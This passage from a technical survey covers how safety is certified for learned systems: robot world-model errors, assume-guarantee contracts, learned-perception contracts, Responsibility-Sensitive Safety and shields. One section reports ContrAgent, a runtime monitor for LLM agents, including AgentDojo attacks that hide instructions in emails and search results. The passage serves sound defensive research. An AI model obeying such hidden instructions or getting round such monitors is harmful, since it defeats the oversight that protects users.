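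To test safety, the team generated hazardous scenes and looked for bad behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand, and when told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors. The real robot did the same when the team rebuilt the scenes with props, so the simulator can find real hazards. But this doesn't establish how many it misses, and a safety certificate would depend on that number. The team cites similar work on driving by the company Wayve, whose GAIA-3 model also uses edited scenes to evaluate safety.

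Most later studies found errors in the more dangerous direction, with models overestimating how often a policy succeeds. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both video models tested made tasks easier than in reality. *ProWorld* (2026) attributes inflated success rates to imagined successes, and adds simulated failures to the training data to reduce them. *DreamTrue* (2026) traces the same bias to failed grasps that the video model turns into completed tasks. The line fitted to its baseline's predictions would give a policy that always fails a success rate of about 9 percent. *PlayWorld* (2026) found that its comparison models made errors when a policy handled objects in ways that were rare in their training data, the same problem as in the helicopter example. The judge that scores the videos can also make errors. In *RoboWorld* (2026), GPT-4o sometimes gave high marks to videos in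 which nothing had moved.

Reported correlations are nevertheless high. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports one of the highest, but its video model replayed actions that each policy had already chosen, so the policy never had to respond to a generated image. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, which compared seven world models with a conventional simulator.

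| Study | Checked against | What it compared | Correlation of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics Team | Real robot | One policy in altered scenes | 0.86 |
| *PlayWorld* | Real robot | Policies with varied designs and tasks | 0.88 |
| *ProWorld* | Real robot | 3 policies, 4 tasks | 0.95 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Real robot | 6 policies, actions supplied | 0.98 |
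| Zhang and colleagues | Conventional simulator | 5 policies, 20 tasks, 7 world models | −0.31 to 0.60 |

When Zhang and colleagues ran the conventional simulator twice, the two sets of results correlated at 0.94, so chance explains little of the gap. Part of the difference from the other studies may come from how Zhang and colleagues computed the figure, which was to correlate the five policies within each task and then average. Pooling easy and hard tasks instead can produce a high correlation even if the model separates policies poorly.

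They also looked for small changes in a scene that make a policy fail, and chose 60 pairs of similar scenes with sharply different success rates. The world models understated the difference in 95 percent of 420 predictions. One policy picked up a bottle every time when it was turned by 60 degrees and never when it was turned by 80. Four of the seven models predicted that the larger turn would help, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points. A developer relying on any of them would have believed that the policy was safe in conditions where it always failed.

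Even a correlation of 1 would not be enough for a certificate, because a simulator that halved every success rate or every accident rate would still have a correlation of 1. Correlation helps a developer choose between policies, but a safety specification usually limits the rate itself.

### Accuracy claims that survive a new policy

An average error measured on one policy's runs is evidence about other policies only under an extra assumption about how different they are. If no policy in some class visits any combination of state and action more than 20 times as often as the test data did, a measured average error of 0.0001 guarantees an average error of at most 0.002 for every policy in the class. Zhu and colleagues give another bound for policies that choose almost the same actions as the tested one. If the policies' action probabilities differ by at most δ in total variation distance in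 every state, their visited distributions differ by at most tδ after t choices. An update that changes one decision in 10,000 can then raise the model's average error at any of the first 100 steps by at most 0.01. This bound is useful for small updates, but a newly trained policy will usually be too different from the tested one.

A bound on the error for every state and action doesn't depend on the policy, so it still holds after a policy is optimized against the model. The search may find the model's worst error, but that error is within the bound. Establishing such a bound can take many tests, however. By the formula of Zhu and colleagues, an auditor needs about 6.3 million tests to estimate every transition probability distribution in a world with 16 states and four actions to within 0.01, with 95 percent confidence. Reusing an audit reduces the number of tests per comparison. In one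 of their smaller experiments, a shared audit for 200 comparisons took 664 tests, while a new audit for each comparison would have taken 350,400 in total.

If others react to the agent, even this bound can fail unless the state includes what they have learned about the agent. The alternative is a model that allows every response they could make. For example, a traffic model in which any driver may cut in whenever it is physically possible remains true however drivers' habits change, but a car that relies on it will have to drive more cautiously.

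Nobody can test every state of a physical system, so engineers usually derive such bounds from physics and limit them to a declared range. The certificate for the drifting cart covered any steering command the motor can execute, but only within 2 m of the centre line. The model's supplier can give that guarantee without knowing the policy. The guarantee no longer holds if the cart leaves that range, and only the policy can keep the cart inside it.

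## Assume-guarantee contracts between a model and a policy

Engineers write dependencies like the one between the drifting cart's model and its policy as assume-guarantee contracts. Each contract specifies a property that one component must have whenever its surroundings meet a stated assumption. If the contracts are compatible, a certifier can check each component against its own contract and derive the guarantee for the whole system from the contracts alone.

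### Assumptions, guarantees and refinement

*Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste et al., 2018) describes a contract as an assumption A and a guarantee G, each a set of possible behaviours. A component satisfies the contract if each of its possible behaviours is either in G or outside A, so the contract doesn't restrict what it does when the assumption fails. For example, if a sensor's contract assumes clear weather and guarantees an error of at most 1 m, the sensor can return random numbers in fog and still satisfy the contract. Every component satisfies a contract whose assumption can never hold, so a certifier also has to check that some environment can meet A.

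One contract refines another if it assumes no more and, wherever the other's assumption holds, promises at least as much. If a contract requires a sensor to be accurate to 1 m in clear weather, a sensor that is accurate to half a metre in clear weather and light rain satisfies it, but one that is accurate to 10 cm only at night doesn't, because the contract also covers clear days. A developer can replace a component without checking the rest of the system again if the new component's contract refines the old one's.

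Joining two components produces a new contract. In the version that Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, use, the joint guarantee is that each component keeps its own contract. The joint assumption is

(A₁ and A₂) or (A₁ and not G₁) or (A₂ and not G₂).

In the last two cases, a component breaks its contract. A certified component never does this, so including these cases is safe, and it lets one component's guarantee replace another's assumption. Suppose the braking car's perception system assumes clear weather and guarantees readings within 1 m of the truth. The controller assumes a dry road and readings within 1 m, and guarantees that the car stops before the obstacle. The joint assumption is true whenever the weather is clear and the road is dry, because either the readings are within 1 m and both assumptions hold, or perception has broken its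 contract. The car's operator must ensure clear weather and a dry road, but doesn't need to know about sensor errors.

Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003), in *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification*, state the simplest proof rule of this kind:

1. Under assumption A, component M₁ guarantees property P.
2. Component M₂ guarantees A without assuming anything.
3. Therefore M₁ and M₂ together guarantee P.

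Assuming good conditions, M₁ is the controller, M₂ is perception, A is the 1 m bound and P is the absence of a collision. The arithmetic behind the 12 m threshold proves step 1, and measurements on a test track support step 2. The joining step is hardly in doubt, because *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* proves the main theorems of a general contract theory in the proof assistant Coq.

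Composing contracts can also reveal assumptions that neither component's contract states. Narter and colleagues worked out the joint contract of an emergency-braking system, in which a supervisor issues speed commands and a vehicle follows them to within 0.5 m/s. The supervisor treats an obstacle within 10 m as urgent and one between 10 and 15 m as a warning. When neither signal is active, it may command a speed in m/s as low as a tenth of the distance in metres, such as 1.8 m/s at 18 m. But the vehicle's contract allows only driving commands of at least 2 m/s. The computed contract therefore assumes that whenever there is no warning, the obstacle is at least 20 m away.

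### Two promises that rely on each other

The basic rule requires perception to deliver its guarantee unconditionally. Suppose instead that motion blur restricts the 1 m bound to speeds of up to 10 m/s, and that the controller sets the speed from the readings. It aims for 9 m/s, but each metre of error in a reading can make it drive up to 1 m/s faster. The contracts are now:

- Perception: if the speed never exceeds 10 m/s, every reading is within 1 m of the truth.
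- Controller: if every reading is within 1 m of the truth, the speed never exceeds 10 m/s and the car stops before the obstacle.

Both guarantees can fail even when each component satisfies its contract and each guarantee supplies the other's assumption. Suppose the first reading, taken at 9 m/s, is 5 m too long, and the car then speeds up to 14 m/s. Perception satisfies its contract because the speed exceeded 10 m/s during the run, even though the perception error came first. The controller satisfies its contract because a reading was wrong. The car may crash without either component violating its contract. For these two contracts, the joint assumption in the composition formula excludes the runs in which the speed limit and the error bound both fail, so someone still has to rule those runs out.

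The repair is to make each promise depend only on the past:

- Perception: if the speed has been at most 10 m/s up to now, the current reading is within 1 m of the truth.
- Controller: if every reading up to now has been within 1 m of the truth, the speed stays at or below 10 m/s until the next reading.

The bad run now breaks perception's contract, since the car was doing only 9 m/s at the first reading. If both components satisfy these stricter contracts, the first reading is accurate, so the speed stays within the limit until the next reading, which is then accurate too, and so on by induction over time. Any first failure would have to come from a component whose assumptions had held until then, which its contract rules out. Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport developed general rules of this kind in the early 1990s, and Kenneth McMillan later used them to verify hardware designs. The drifting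 cart's certificate relied on the same induction. As long as the cart has stayed in range, the model is accurate enough to keep it there for another step.

The argument needs a delay somewhere in the loop. If the speed and the reading each responded instantly to the other, a wrong reading and an excessive speed could appear together, with neither coming first. The argument also needs promises that can only be broken at a definite moment. Suppose two robots at a doorway each promise to go through eventually, provided that the other eventually does. Both can wait forever without breaking their promises, so there is no first failure to find. Promises without a deadline need stricter rules, which McMillan also studied.

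### Small-gain conditions

The car's contracts contain fixed numbers, 10 m/s and 1 m. *A Small Gain Theorem for Parametric Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Kim, Arcak and Seshia, 2017) replaces such numbers with parameters. Perception could then guarantee, for any v, an error of at most 0.1v metres if the speed is at most v m/s. The controller could guarantee, for any e, a speed of at most 9 + e m/s if the error is at most e metres.

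Suppose the motor can't drive the car faster than 30 m/s. The perception contract then limits the error to 3 m, and the controller's contract limits the speed to 12 m/s. Applying the contracts again lowers the limits to 1.2 m and 10.2 m/s, and further rounds bring them toward 1 m and 10 m/s. Each round multiplies the excess over these final values by 0.1, the product of the two contracts' multipliers (0.1 for perception and 1 for the controller). Control engineers call this product the loop gain, and the limits settle whenever it is below 1. If each metre of error could add 12 m/s, the loop gain would be 1.2. A speed limit of 30 m/s would then yield only a limit of 45 m/s, so the contracts would provide no useful guarantee for the combined system.

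This argument needs a starting limit that holds for some independent reason, such as the power of the motor. Unlike the induction over time, it works without a delay in the loop.

The classical small-gain theorem uses the same condition to prove that a feedback loop is stable, and Kim and colleagues derive the theorem as a special case. Their version also covers properties such as recurrence, and they use it to certify that two connected stretches of freeway will have intermittent congestion. The check on Doyle's loop, which multiplied the two suppliers' figures by the actuator error, was also a small-gain condition. The coupling condition in H-infinity control has a similar form. Al Khatib and Zamani use a condition of this type to design a controller for each component of a network separately.

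### Guarantees that sometimes fail

Few sensors stay within an error bound on every reading. Suppose each reading is off by more than 1 m with probability at most 0.00001, and the car takes 50 readings during its approach. By the union bound, the probability that at least one reading is off by more than 1 m is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, which is at most 50 × 0.00001 = 0.0005. The car therefore stops in time with probability at least 0.9995.

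This calculation doesn't require the failures to be independent. If they were, the chance of at least one bad reading would be 0.00049988, which is almost the same. If all 50 readings always failed together, it would be 0.00001.

The sum also works for circular contracts. A bad reading can push the speed above 10 m/s, and the perception guarantee then no longer covers later readings. But the sum only has to include the first failure, and the speed is within the limit until then.

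A shared cause of failure, such as fog, affects what the per-reading figure means. Suppose fog covers one approach in a thousand, and perception fails at 1 percent of readings in fog and never otherwise. The average failure rate is then 0.00001 per reading, and the limit of 0.0005 is correct for approaches in general, but the limit for an approach in fog is 0.5. If the failures within fog are independent, about 40 percent of foggy approaches include at least one bad reading. In a valley where fog covers one approach in ten, the average rises to 0.001 per reading and the limit to 0.05, even with the same sensor and controller.

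A certificate therefore has to state the mix of weather conditions its figure is based on, unless the perception contract assumes clear weather and a fog detector or an operating rule guarantees that this assumption holds.

Shared causes lead to the largest errors when a safety argument multiplies probabilities. Suppose the car has two such sensors and crashes only if both fail at the same reading. If the failures are independent, the probability of a crash is 0.00001², or one in ten billion. But if the same fog covers both sensors, and they fail independently within it, the probability is 0.001 × 0.01², or one in ten million. Assuming independence would understate the risk by a factor of a thousand.

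### Computing the assumption

So far, an engineer has had to choose the assumption, and the choice can be stricter than necessary. In the original example, the car drives at a constant 10 m/s and travels 1 m between readings, so it takes exactly one reading when it is more than 10 m and at most 11 m from the obstacle. The car stops in time if and only if this reading or an earlier one shows 12 m or less, so that condition is the weakest assumption under which the controller is safe. It allows readings that are too short, and errors of any size at 40 m. Testing it would take much less work than testing a 1 m error bound at every distance.

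Cobleigh and colleagues automate this search for software with a finite number of states. They use L*, an algorithm that reconstructs an unknown automaton by asking questions about it. Here the unknown automaton describes the weakest assumption under which M₁ guarantees P. L* asks whether particular sequences of actions by M₁'s surroundings could make M₁ violate P. A model checker, which explores every state that a program can reach, supplies the answers. L* then proposes an assumption, and the model checker tries it in the basic rule:

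- If M₁ can still violate P, the assumption is too weak, and the failing run shows L* what to exclude.
- If M₁ is safe and M₂ satisfies the assumption, P holds for the whole system.
- If M₁ is safe but M₂ breaks the assumption, the model checker replays M₂'s behaviour on M₁. Either M₁ now violates P, which means that the system has a real fault, or the assumption was too strict and L* relaxes it.

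The process always ends, often before it reaches the weakest assumption. Cobleigh and colleagues applied it to part of the control software of K9, an experimental NASA Mars rover. In their experience, the simple non-circular rule was the most useful for safety properties.

Splitting a system saves work only if the assumption is much simpler than the component it stands for. For an assumption with n states, L* can make up to n − 1 wrong proposals, each of which needs model checking, and the upper bound on its other queries grows roughly with the square of n. If two components exchange many detailed signals, the assumption may be about as large as M₂, and checking the whole system once would take less computation. Pasareanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008) reduce this work by starting with a few of the components' shared actions and adding others only when necessary. They report case studies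 in which learning assumptions scaled significantly better than checking the whole system.

The saving also depends on where one divides the system, and it can be large with a good division. *Learning-based Symbolic Assume-guarantee Reasoning with Automatic Decomposition*, by Nam and Alur, uses an algorithm to choose the division. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, look for inductive invariants, which are statements that are true at the start and that every step preserves. They prove each component's contract with a local invariant, and the local invariants together form an invariant for the whole system. With some human help, they used this method to verify a MongoDB database protocol that no existing automatic method of finding invariants could handle.

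Given a goal for the whole system and one component's contract, Narter and colleagues use an operation called the quotient to compute the least demanding contract for the other component. In the braking example, they took the vehicle's contract as given and computed the supervisor's. If the obstacle is d metres away, the supervisor must command a speed of at most d − 1.5 m/s, which over one second leaves a 1 m gap and 0.5 m for the vehicle's tracking error. A certifier could use the same operation to find how accurate perception must be for a given controller.

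The answers are safe but can be stricter than necessary. Computing time depends heavily on how many internal variables the software has to eliminate. The braking example took about a second. In a synthetic test with true-or-false variables, the time for one elimination step rose from 0.06 seconds with two variables to 27 seconds with six, and exceeded ten minutes with eight.

### Contracts for language models and robot teams

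*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies contracts to language models that call software tools. Its system, ContrAgent, records the agent's tool calls and checks them against rules about their order, number and content. The assumption concerns what the environment supplies, such as tool results and permissions, and the guarantee concerns what the agent does. One contract requires approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42. If the agent proposes a refund of $50, ContrAgent blocks the call before it runs and tells the agent why.

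Xiao and colleagues tested this on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures, using Google's older Gemini 2.5 Flash model:

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, putting the procedure in the prompt blocked only 45 percent of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98 percent. However, the share of permitted tasks completed under ContrAgent fell to 68 percent, so the completion rate depends on the model. A developer can therefore keep the safety contracts when replacing the language model, but would have to measure performance again.

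The protection was less complete on AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions in emails and search results. In recorded runs of 22 models, ContrAgent reduced the share of successful attacks from 18 to 5.3 percent. Most of the attacks it missed, such as those that only distracted the agent, involved no malicious tool call. The contracts also took their lists of legitimate recipients from each task's reference solution, and a real deployment may have no such list.

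Checking contracts can also reveal faults that outcome tests miss. In another set of customer-service tests, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 reached the right outcome in all four attempts on 25 to 60 percent of tasks, depending on the domain, but it broke a rule at least once on every one of those tasks. Most violations were of a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks with four successes and no violations was 19 to 59 percent.

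These results concern the policy. ContrAgent can detect a failed assumption only if the failure appears in the record, and it relies on the surrounding software to report events accurately. If an authorization service returns a well-formed but false approval, the refund goes through. Xiao and colleagues check whether contracts conflict with one another but leave composing the contracts of several agents to future work.

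*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) combines contracts, including circular ones, for teams of learning agents. In its smallest example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is both choosing 1. If each agent may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both must always choose 0. But if the second agent promises to choose 0, the first can safely choose 1, which may give the team a higher reward.

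Before training, their algorithm looks for a set of states in which each agent can have its own list of permitted actions, and any combination of those actions keeps the team in the set. By induction, a team that starts in the set never leaves it. In one benchmark, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through, and the runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Without promises from the door holders, the comparison method had to keep the runner away from the doors. In the largest test cases, the algorithm examined up to 12,001 combinations of promises and certified up to 390. The certificates depend on a finite model that includes every possible next state relevant to the promises, so they also need a claim about that model.

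*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) adds success probabilities to these contracts. Each contract specifies a subtask, a time limit and a success probability that an agent must reach from the worst possible starting state. Only one subtask runs at a time, and idle agents must not interfere. The success probabilities then multiply, so a team that needs five subtasks in a row, each with a success probability of at least 0.99, succeeds with probability at least 0.95.

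In one task, a chess king, knight and rook open gates for one another in a maze. The training algorithm measured how well each piece performed its subtasks, reassigned those that fell short, and switched to another route through the maze. On three other benchmarks, the trained teams completed every evaluation run, and comparable methods needed about 7 to 11 times as much training time. But Klukas and Neary estimated the success probabilities from sample runs, and they note that these estimates are not certified lower bounds. Certifying a contract would require a bound that holds for every starting state the contract allows.

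## Contracts for systems with learned perception

The perception contracts so far guaranteed something simple, such as readings within 1 m of the truth. That guarantee is hard to check if a neural network computes the reading from a camera image. Nobody can define which arrays of pixels are correct images of a runway, and the same spot on the runway looks different at noon, at dusk and in rain. Methods for proving facts about neural networks work only on networks of modest size and cover only part of the possible inputs.

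To get around this, engineers replace the network with a table of its measured errors, work backwards from the controller to what it needs from perception, or bound the network's error as a function of the true state.

### A table of measured errors

Much of this work uses an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. Its 24-layer network, TaxiNet, takes a camera image and estimates the plane's distance from the centre line and its angle to the line. A controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. The plane must stay within 8 m of the line and within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

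In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues divided the distances into five bands and the angles into three. They ran the network on 11,108 labelled images from Boeing and counted how often it reported each band for each true band. The network recognized a plane pointing left 96 percent of the time, one pointing straight ahead 67 percent, and one pointing right only 52 percent.

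They then replaced the camera and the network with a random draw at these frequencies. This leaves a small random process, and a model checker can compute its risk of failure. The size of the table depends on the number of bands, not the size of the network, so computing the risk over 30 steps takes less than a tenth of a second.

The published frequencies show how perception errors can lead to failure. Suppose the plane is on the centre line and pointing straight ahead. The controller wrongly steers right with probability 27 percent, mostly because the network estimates that the plane points left. The plane is now right of the line and pointing right. The controller then steers right again with probability 3.7 percent, which takes the plane past 35 degrees. The chance of this happening in the first two steps is about 0.27 × 0.037, or 1 percent. This figure is not realistic for an aircraft,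 because each command in this coarse model turns the plane by a whole band.

The table also has sampling errors. In 398 images taken far to the left of the line, the network never placed the plane on the right, so the model gives that mistake a probability of zero. Its true rate could still be as high as 0.75 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals for the final risk, but the calculation became too slow beyond a horizon of four steps, and it left out mistakes absent from the data.

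A larger problem is that the images must represent the conditions the plane will meet. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split the images by lighting. TaxiNet estimated the heading band correctly in 91 percent of the bright images and 54 percent of the dark ones. They built a table for each and computed the highest risk of straying too far from the line over 40 steps, for a plane that starts on the line and pointing straight with probability at least 0.9:

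| Lighting | Risk of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

The single table is ten times too pessimistic in good light and far too optimistic in the dark. It describes a taxiway where the lighting changes at random at every step, but darkness lasts, so the errors it causes persist too. Errors could also persist within one lighting condition. A skid mark that confuses the network may do so in several images in a row, but the model draws a new error at each step.

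Splitting the evidence by lighting also saved computing time. Watson and colleagues summarized the scenarios in 80 seconds and could then combine the summaries in any order with almost no further computing time. Analysing a sequence of 64 bright scenarios as a single system took 482 seconds, and each new sequence would need its own analysis.

### The weakest assumption about perception

The second method needs no data from the network. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, started from the controller and a model of how the plane moves. They checked that the plane is safe when all the network's estimates are correct. Then they let the estimates take any values and ruled out every sequence of estimates that could lead to a failure. The remaining sequences form the weakest assumption that keeps the plane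 safe.

The assumption is much simpler than the system it came from. With three distance bands, the assumption has seven states, while the controller and plane together have 99. With 101 bands, the assumption has 301 states and the controller and plane have 92,709, and the computation takes 82 seconds.

The requirement also allows harmless mistakes. If the plane is right of the line and pointing right, the network may report that it is right of the line and pointing straight, or on the line and pointing right. Both reports make the controller turn left, as the correct one would. Developers can test the network against requirements like this one without defining a correct image.

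However, nobody can prove that the network meets the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest checking it with a runtime monitor that stops the plane when the network's estimates violate it. This keeps the plane safe in the model whatever the network does, but the monitor may stop it early. The error rates reported for the three-band version imply that the monitor would stop about 8 percent of runs by the second reading and about half by the tenth. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that the probability of a stop approaches 1 as runs get longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

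The method no longer needs a claim about the network's accuracy, but it needs a stronger claim about the plane, because the guarantee now depends on the plane's model. The monitor receives only the estimates, but these determine the commands, and in a deterministic model the commands determine the plane's position. If a gust pushes the real plane sideways, its position no longer matches the one the monitor's rules are based on.

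### Error bounds that depend on the true state

A perception contract gives, for each true state, a set of estimates that the network may return. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require two things of it:

- Conformance: within a stated range of states and surroundings, the network's estimate always belongs to the set.
- Correctness: the system stays safe whichever estimates from the set the controller receives.

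These are the model claim and the policy claim, and the set is the interface between them. The range of states has to include every state the system will reach, which seems circular because those states depend on the estimates. In practice, one can start with a very wide range and then use the contract to prove that the system stays within a much smaller one.

The permitted error can vary with the state, so the bound can be tighter where perception is more accurate. In *Assuring Safety of Vision-Based Swarm Formation Control* (2022), for example, drones estimate one another's positions from images. The error bound grows with distance, and faster in thicker fog, until the safety condition fails.

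Li and colleagues applied the method to an aircraft that lands by camera, starting 2.3 km from the touchdown point. Their algorithm learns the sets from sampled images and computes all the paths the aircraft could then take. If any path leaves the safe corridor, the algorithm discards lighting conditions in which the network performs badly, divides the starting positions into smaller groups, and tries again. After 12 rounds, it had a set of lighting conditions for which it could prove the landing safe, provided the network conforms.

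Some of the discarded conditions were unexpected. Glare hid the runway markings when daylight was nearly normal and the sun was at certain angles. In dimmer light, sun at the same angles helped. In simulation, all 30 landings under the remaining conditions were safe, and 8 of 10 under the discarded conditions were unsafe.

The network didn't fully conform to the contract, though. Li and colleagues aimed for 90 percent conformance and measured 92.4 percent, using about 34,500 samples to estimate the rate to within one percentage point at 99.9 percent confidence. In the 30 safe simulated landings, 410 of roughly 30,000 readings fell outside the contract, or about 14 per landing. The proof doesn't cover a landing with even one such reading, so the contract was more useful for identifying dangerous lighting than for bounding the risk. The direct evidence of safety is the 30 simulations, which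 show with 95 percent confidence only that at least 90 percent of such landings succeed.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, invert the contract so that a car can use it while driving. Given an estimate, their method finds a set of states that could have produced it, and the controller acts as if the car were in the most dangerous of them. If the set always contains the true state, the car is provably safe.

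They tested this on simulated cruise control in 54 scenarios that combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With exact positions, the car was safe in all 54. With the learned perception, it was safe only in the nine with clear skies, and in the other 45 it hit the car in front or left its lane. The correction made 33 of these safe and increased driving time by 2.8 percent on average. In the other 12, the true state had at some point been outside the set. This violated the perception claim, so the policy claim still held throughout.

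On new data, the set of possible states contained the true state 91 percent of the time. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) includes such a percentage in its guarantee. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method, to produce a set that contains the true state with a probability the user chooses, and the agent may take only actions permitted in every state in the set. The chosen probability holds for new images only if they resemble the calibration images.

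### Combining tests with proofs

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that accepts different kinds of evidence for different components. It builds on Scenic, a programming language for describing random scenes, such as a car following another in rain. The user lists each component's inputs and outputs and writes contracts in a logic with words such as "always" and "next". For example, one contract for an emergency-braking system requires that whenever the measured distance is below a threshold, the next command is full braking.

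The user can support a contract in three ways:

- Tests: the tool simulates random scenes and computes a lower bound on the probability that the contract holds, at a chosen confidence.
- Proof: the user supplies a proof that the proof assistant Lean can check, and the probability is 1.
- Assumption: the user enters a probability and a confidence, for example from a manufacturer's data sheet.

To combine two contracts, the tool adds their failure probabilities, as in the union bound, and multiplies their confidence levels. The multiplication requires the two pieces of evidence to be independent. For example, two contracts that hold with probabilities 0.99 and 0.96, each at 99.9 percent confidence, together hold with probability at least 0.95 at 99.8 percent confidence. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2025) proves related rules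 for components whose error rates are known only to lie in some range.

The braking system measures distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's accuracy if the air is clear. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are within the error bound, so the median is too, whatever the camera reports. The proof therefore needs no claim about the camera's learned software.

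Both conditions hold in 35 percent of the scenes. Vin and colleagues prove that perception is accurate in those and use all their simulation time on the other 65 percent. They call the operation that joins the two results a weak merge. They also applied the tool to a drone flying along a wall in wind, where the proof covers 53 percent of the scenes. After eight hours of simulation, the lower bounds on the probability of safe behaviour were:

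| System | Testing the whole system | Tests and proofs | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.8% |
| Drone | 99.61% | 99.81% | 99.9% |

For the drone, the upper bound on the probability of failure fell by about half, from 0.39 to 0.19 percent, which is roughly what one would expect from skipping 53 percent of the simulations. For the braking system, the combined method gave a better bound in 15 minutes than whole-system testing did in eight hours, which is too large a gain to come from skipping a third of the simulations. The combined method probably also counts fewer failures, since it assumes some of what whole-system testing had to measure. For instance, it assumes that full braking slows the car as expected with probability at least 99 percent.

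Neither case study contains a real perception network. The simulated camera returns the true distance plus a little random noise, and the drone's sensors work similarly. The sensor guarantees are assumptions, and Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. They show that a split can produce a tighter bound for the same computing time when part of the perception claim comes from another source.

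Writing the proofs may soon be the easy part of the work. Vin and colleagues wrote the braking system's proofs by hand, which took significant time. For the drone, they used Anthropic's Claude Code, which took only a few minutes on a problem of similar complexity. Lean checks every proof, so it would reject an incorrect one from the AI.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The proposal by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, whose road-testing figures appeared at the start, came from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Its planning half, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a set of formal rules about distances and right of way. The best-known rule sets the gap to the car in front. The gap is calculated for the case where the front car brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind keeps accelerating during its response time and then brakes at a guaranteed minimum rate.

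Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s. The car behind takes half a second to respond, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² in that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. If the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s², the car behind needs 65 m to stop and the front car needs 25 m, so the gap must be at least 40 m. If the front car can brake at only 6 m/s², 32 m is enough. The proof is simple, but somebody has to choose these numbers, and the gap will be too short to prevent some crashes if they are too optimistic, or long enough for other drivers to cut in if they are too cautious.

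The proposal reduces the data needed for the sensing half. Suppose a car has three sensing systems and goes wrong only if at least two make a dangerous mistake together. If each does so with probability p per hour, and the mistakes are independent, the risk is at most about 3p². If p is one in 100,000, that is 3 in 10 billion, which meets the target of one in a billion. About 100,000 hours of recorded data could therefore be enough.

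Since exact independence is unrealistic, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require only that joint mistakes be at most c times as frequent as independence would imply. The risk is then at most 3cp², so c can be no larger than about 3 if the risk is to meet the target. But bad weather affects several sensors at once. In the earlier example of two sensors that failed only in fog, c was 1,000, which would put the risk at 300 times the target.

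They reply that sensors tend to fail differently even in the same weather. In heavy rain, a camera may miss a car that is there, while a laser scanner may report an object that isn't, and these errors don't reinforce each other. This is plausible, but it is an engineering argument, not a measurement. Confirming that c is below 3 by counting joint mistakes in ordinary driving would take billions of hours. Testing the sensors together in fog, rain and glare would take less time, but it would cover only the causes that somebody has thought of.

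In the cruise-control experiment by Miao and colleagues, the controllers used the RSS formula for emergency braking. The formula worked when the positions were exact but gave little protection when fog or rain corrupted them.

Driving standards have taken up the planning half more readily than the sensing half. IEEE 2846, published in 2022, lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model for automated driving must account for, including how hard they might brake. It doesn't require RSS, and it leaves others to choose values for the assumptions.

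## Certificates that need only one of the two claims

Contracts divide the evidence between the two claims, but someone still has to establish both and show that they are compatible. Some designs need only one of the claims. A shield can restrict an agent's actions so tightly that its policy no longer matters, and tests of the finished agent can make a world model unnecessary. Other designs keep a model but rely on it less, either by checking it against reality during operation or by allowing for several possible models at once.

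### A limit on harm for every policy

A shield is a filter that restricts an agent to a permitted set of actions in each state. If even the most harmful sequence of permitted actions carries an acceptable risk, nobody has to examine the policy. Delgrange (2026) notes in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that existing methods of this kind often need an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, or don't scale to large problems. Baheri and Wei avoid the first problem by working from a software agent's logs.

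A language model can base its next action on its whole transcript, which has no fixed length. The method therefore begins with engineers reducing the agent's situation to a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent may write files, whether it is in a protected directory, and whether it has already made an irreversible call. Each combination of answers is one state. The actions are types of tool call, plus an action that halts the task and hands control to a person.

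For each state and action, the engineers list every state that could come next, and the logs give an estimate of the probabilities with a confidence set around it. Suppose there are n observations of an action in a state, k possible next states, and R combinations of state and action. With confidence 1 − δ, the total variation distance between the estimated and true probabilities is, for all combinations at once, at most

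√( ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ) / 2n ).

With 4,000 observations, two possible next states, 100 combinations and 95 percent confidence, this is 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points.

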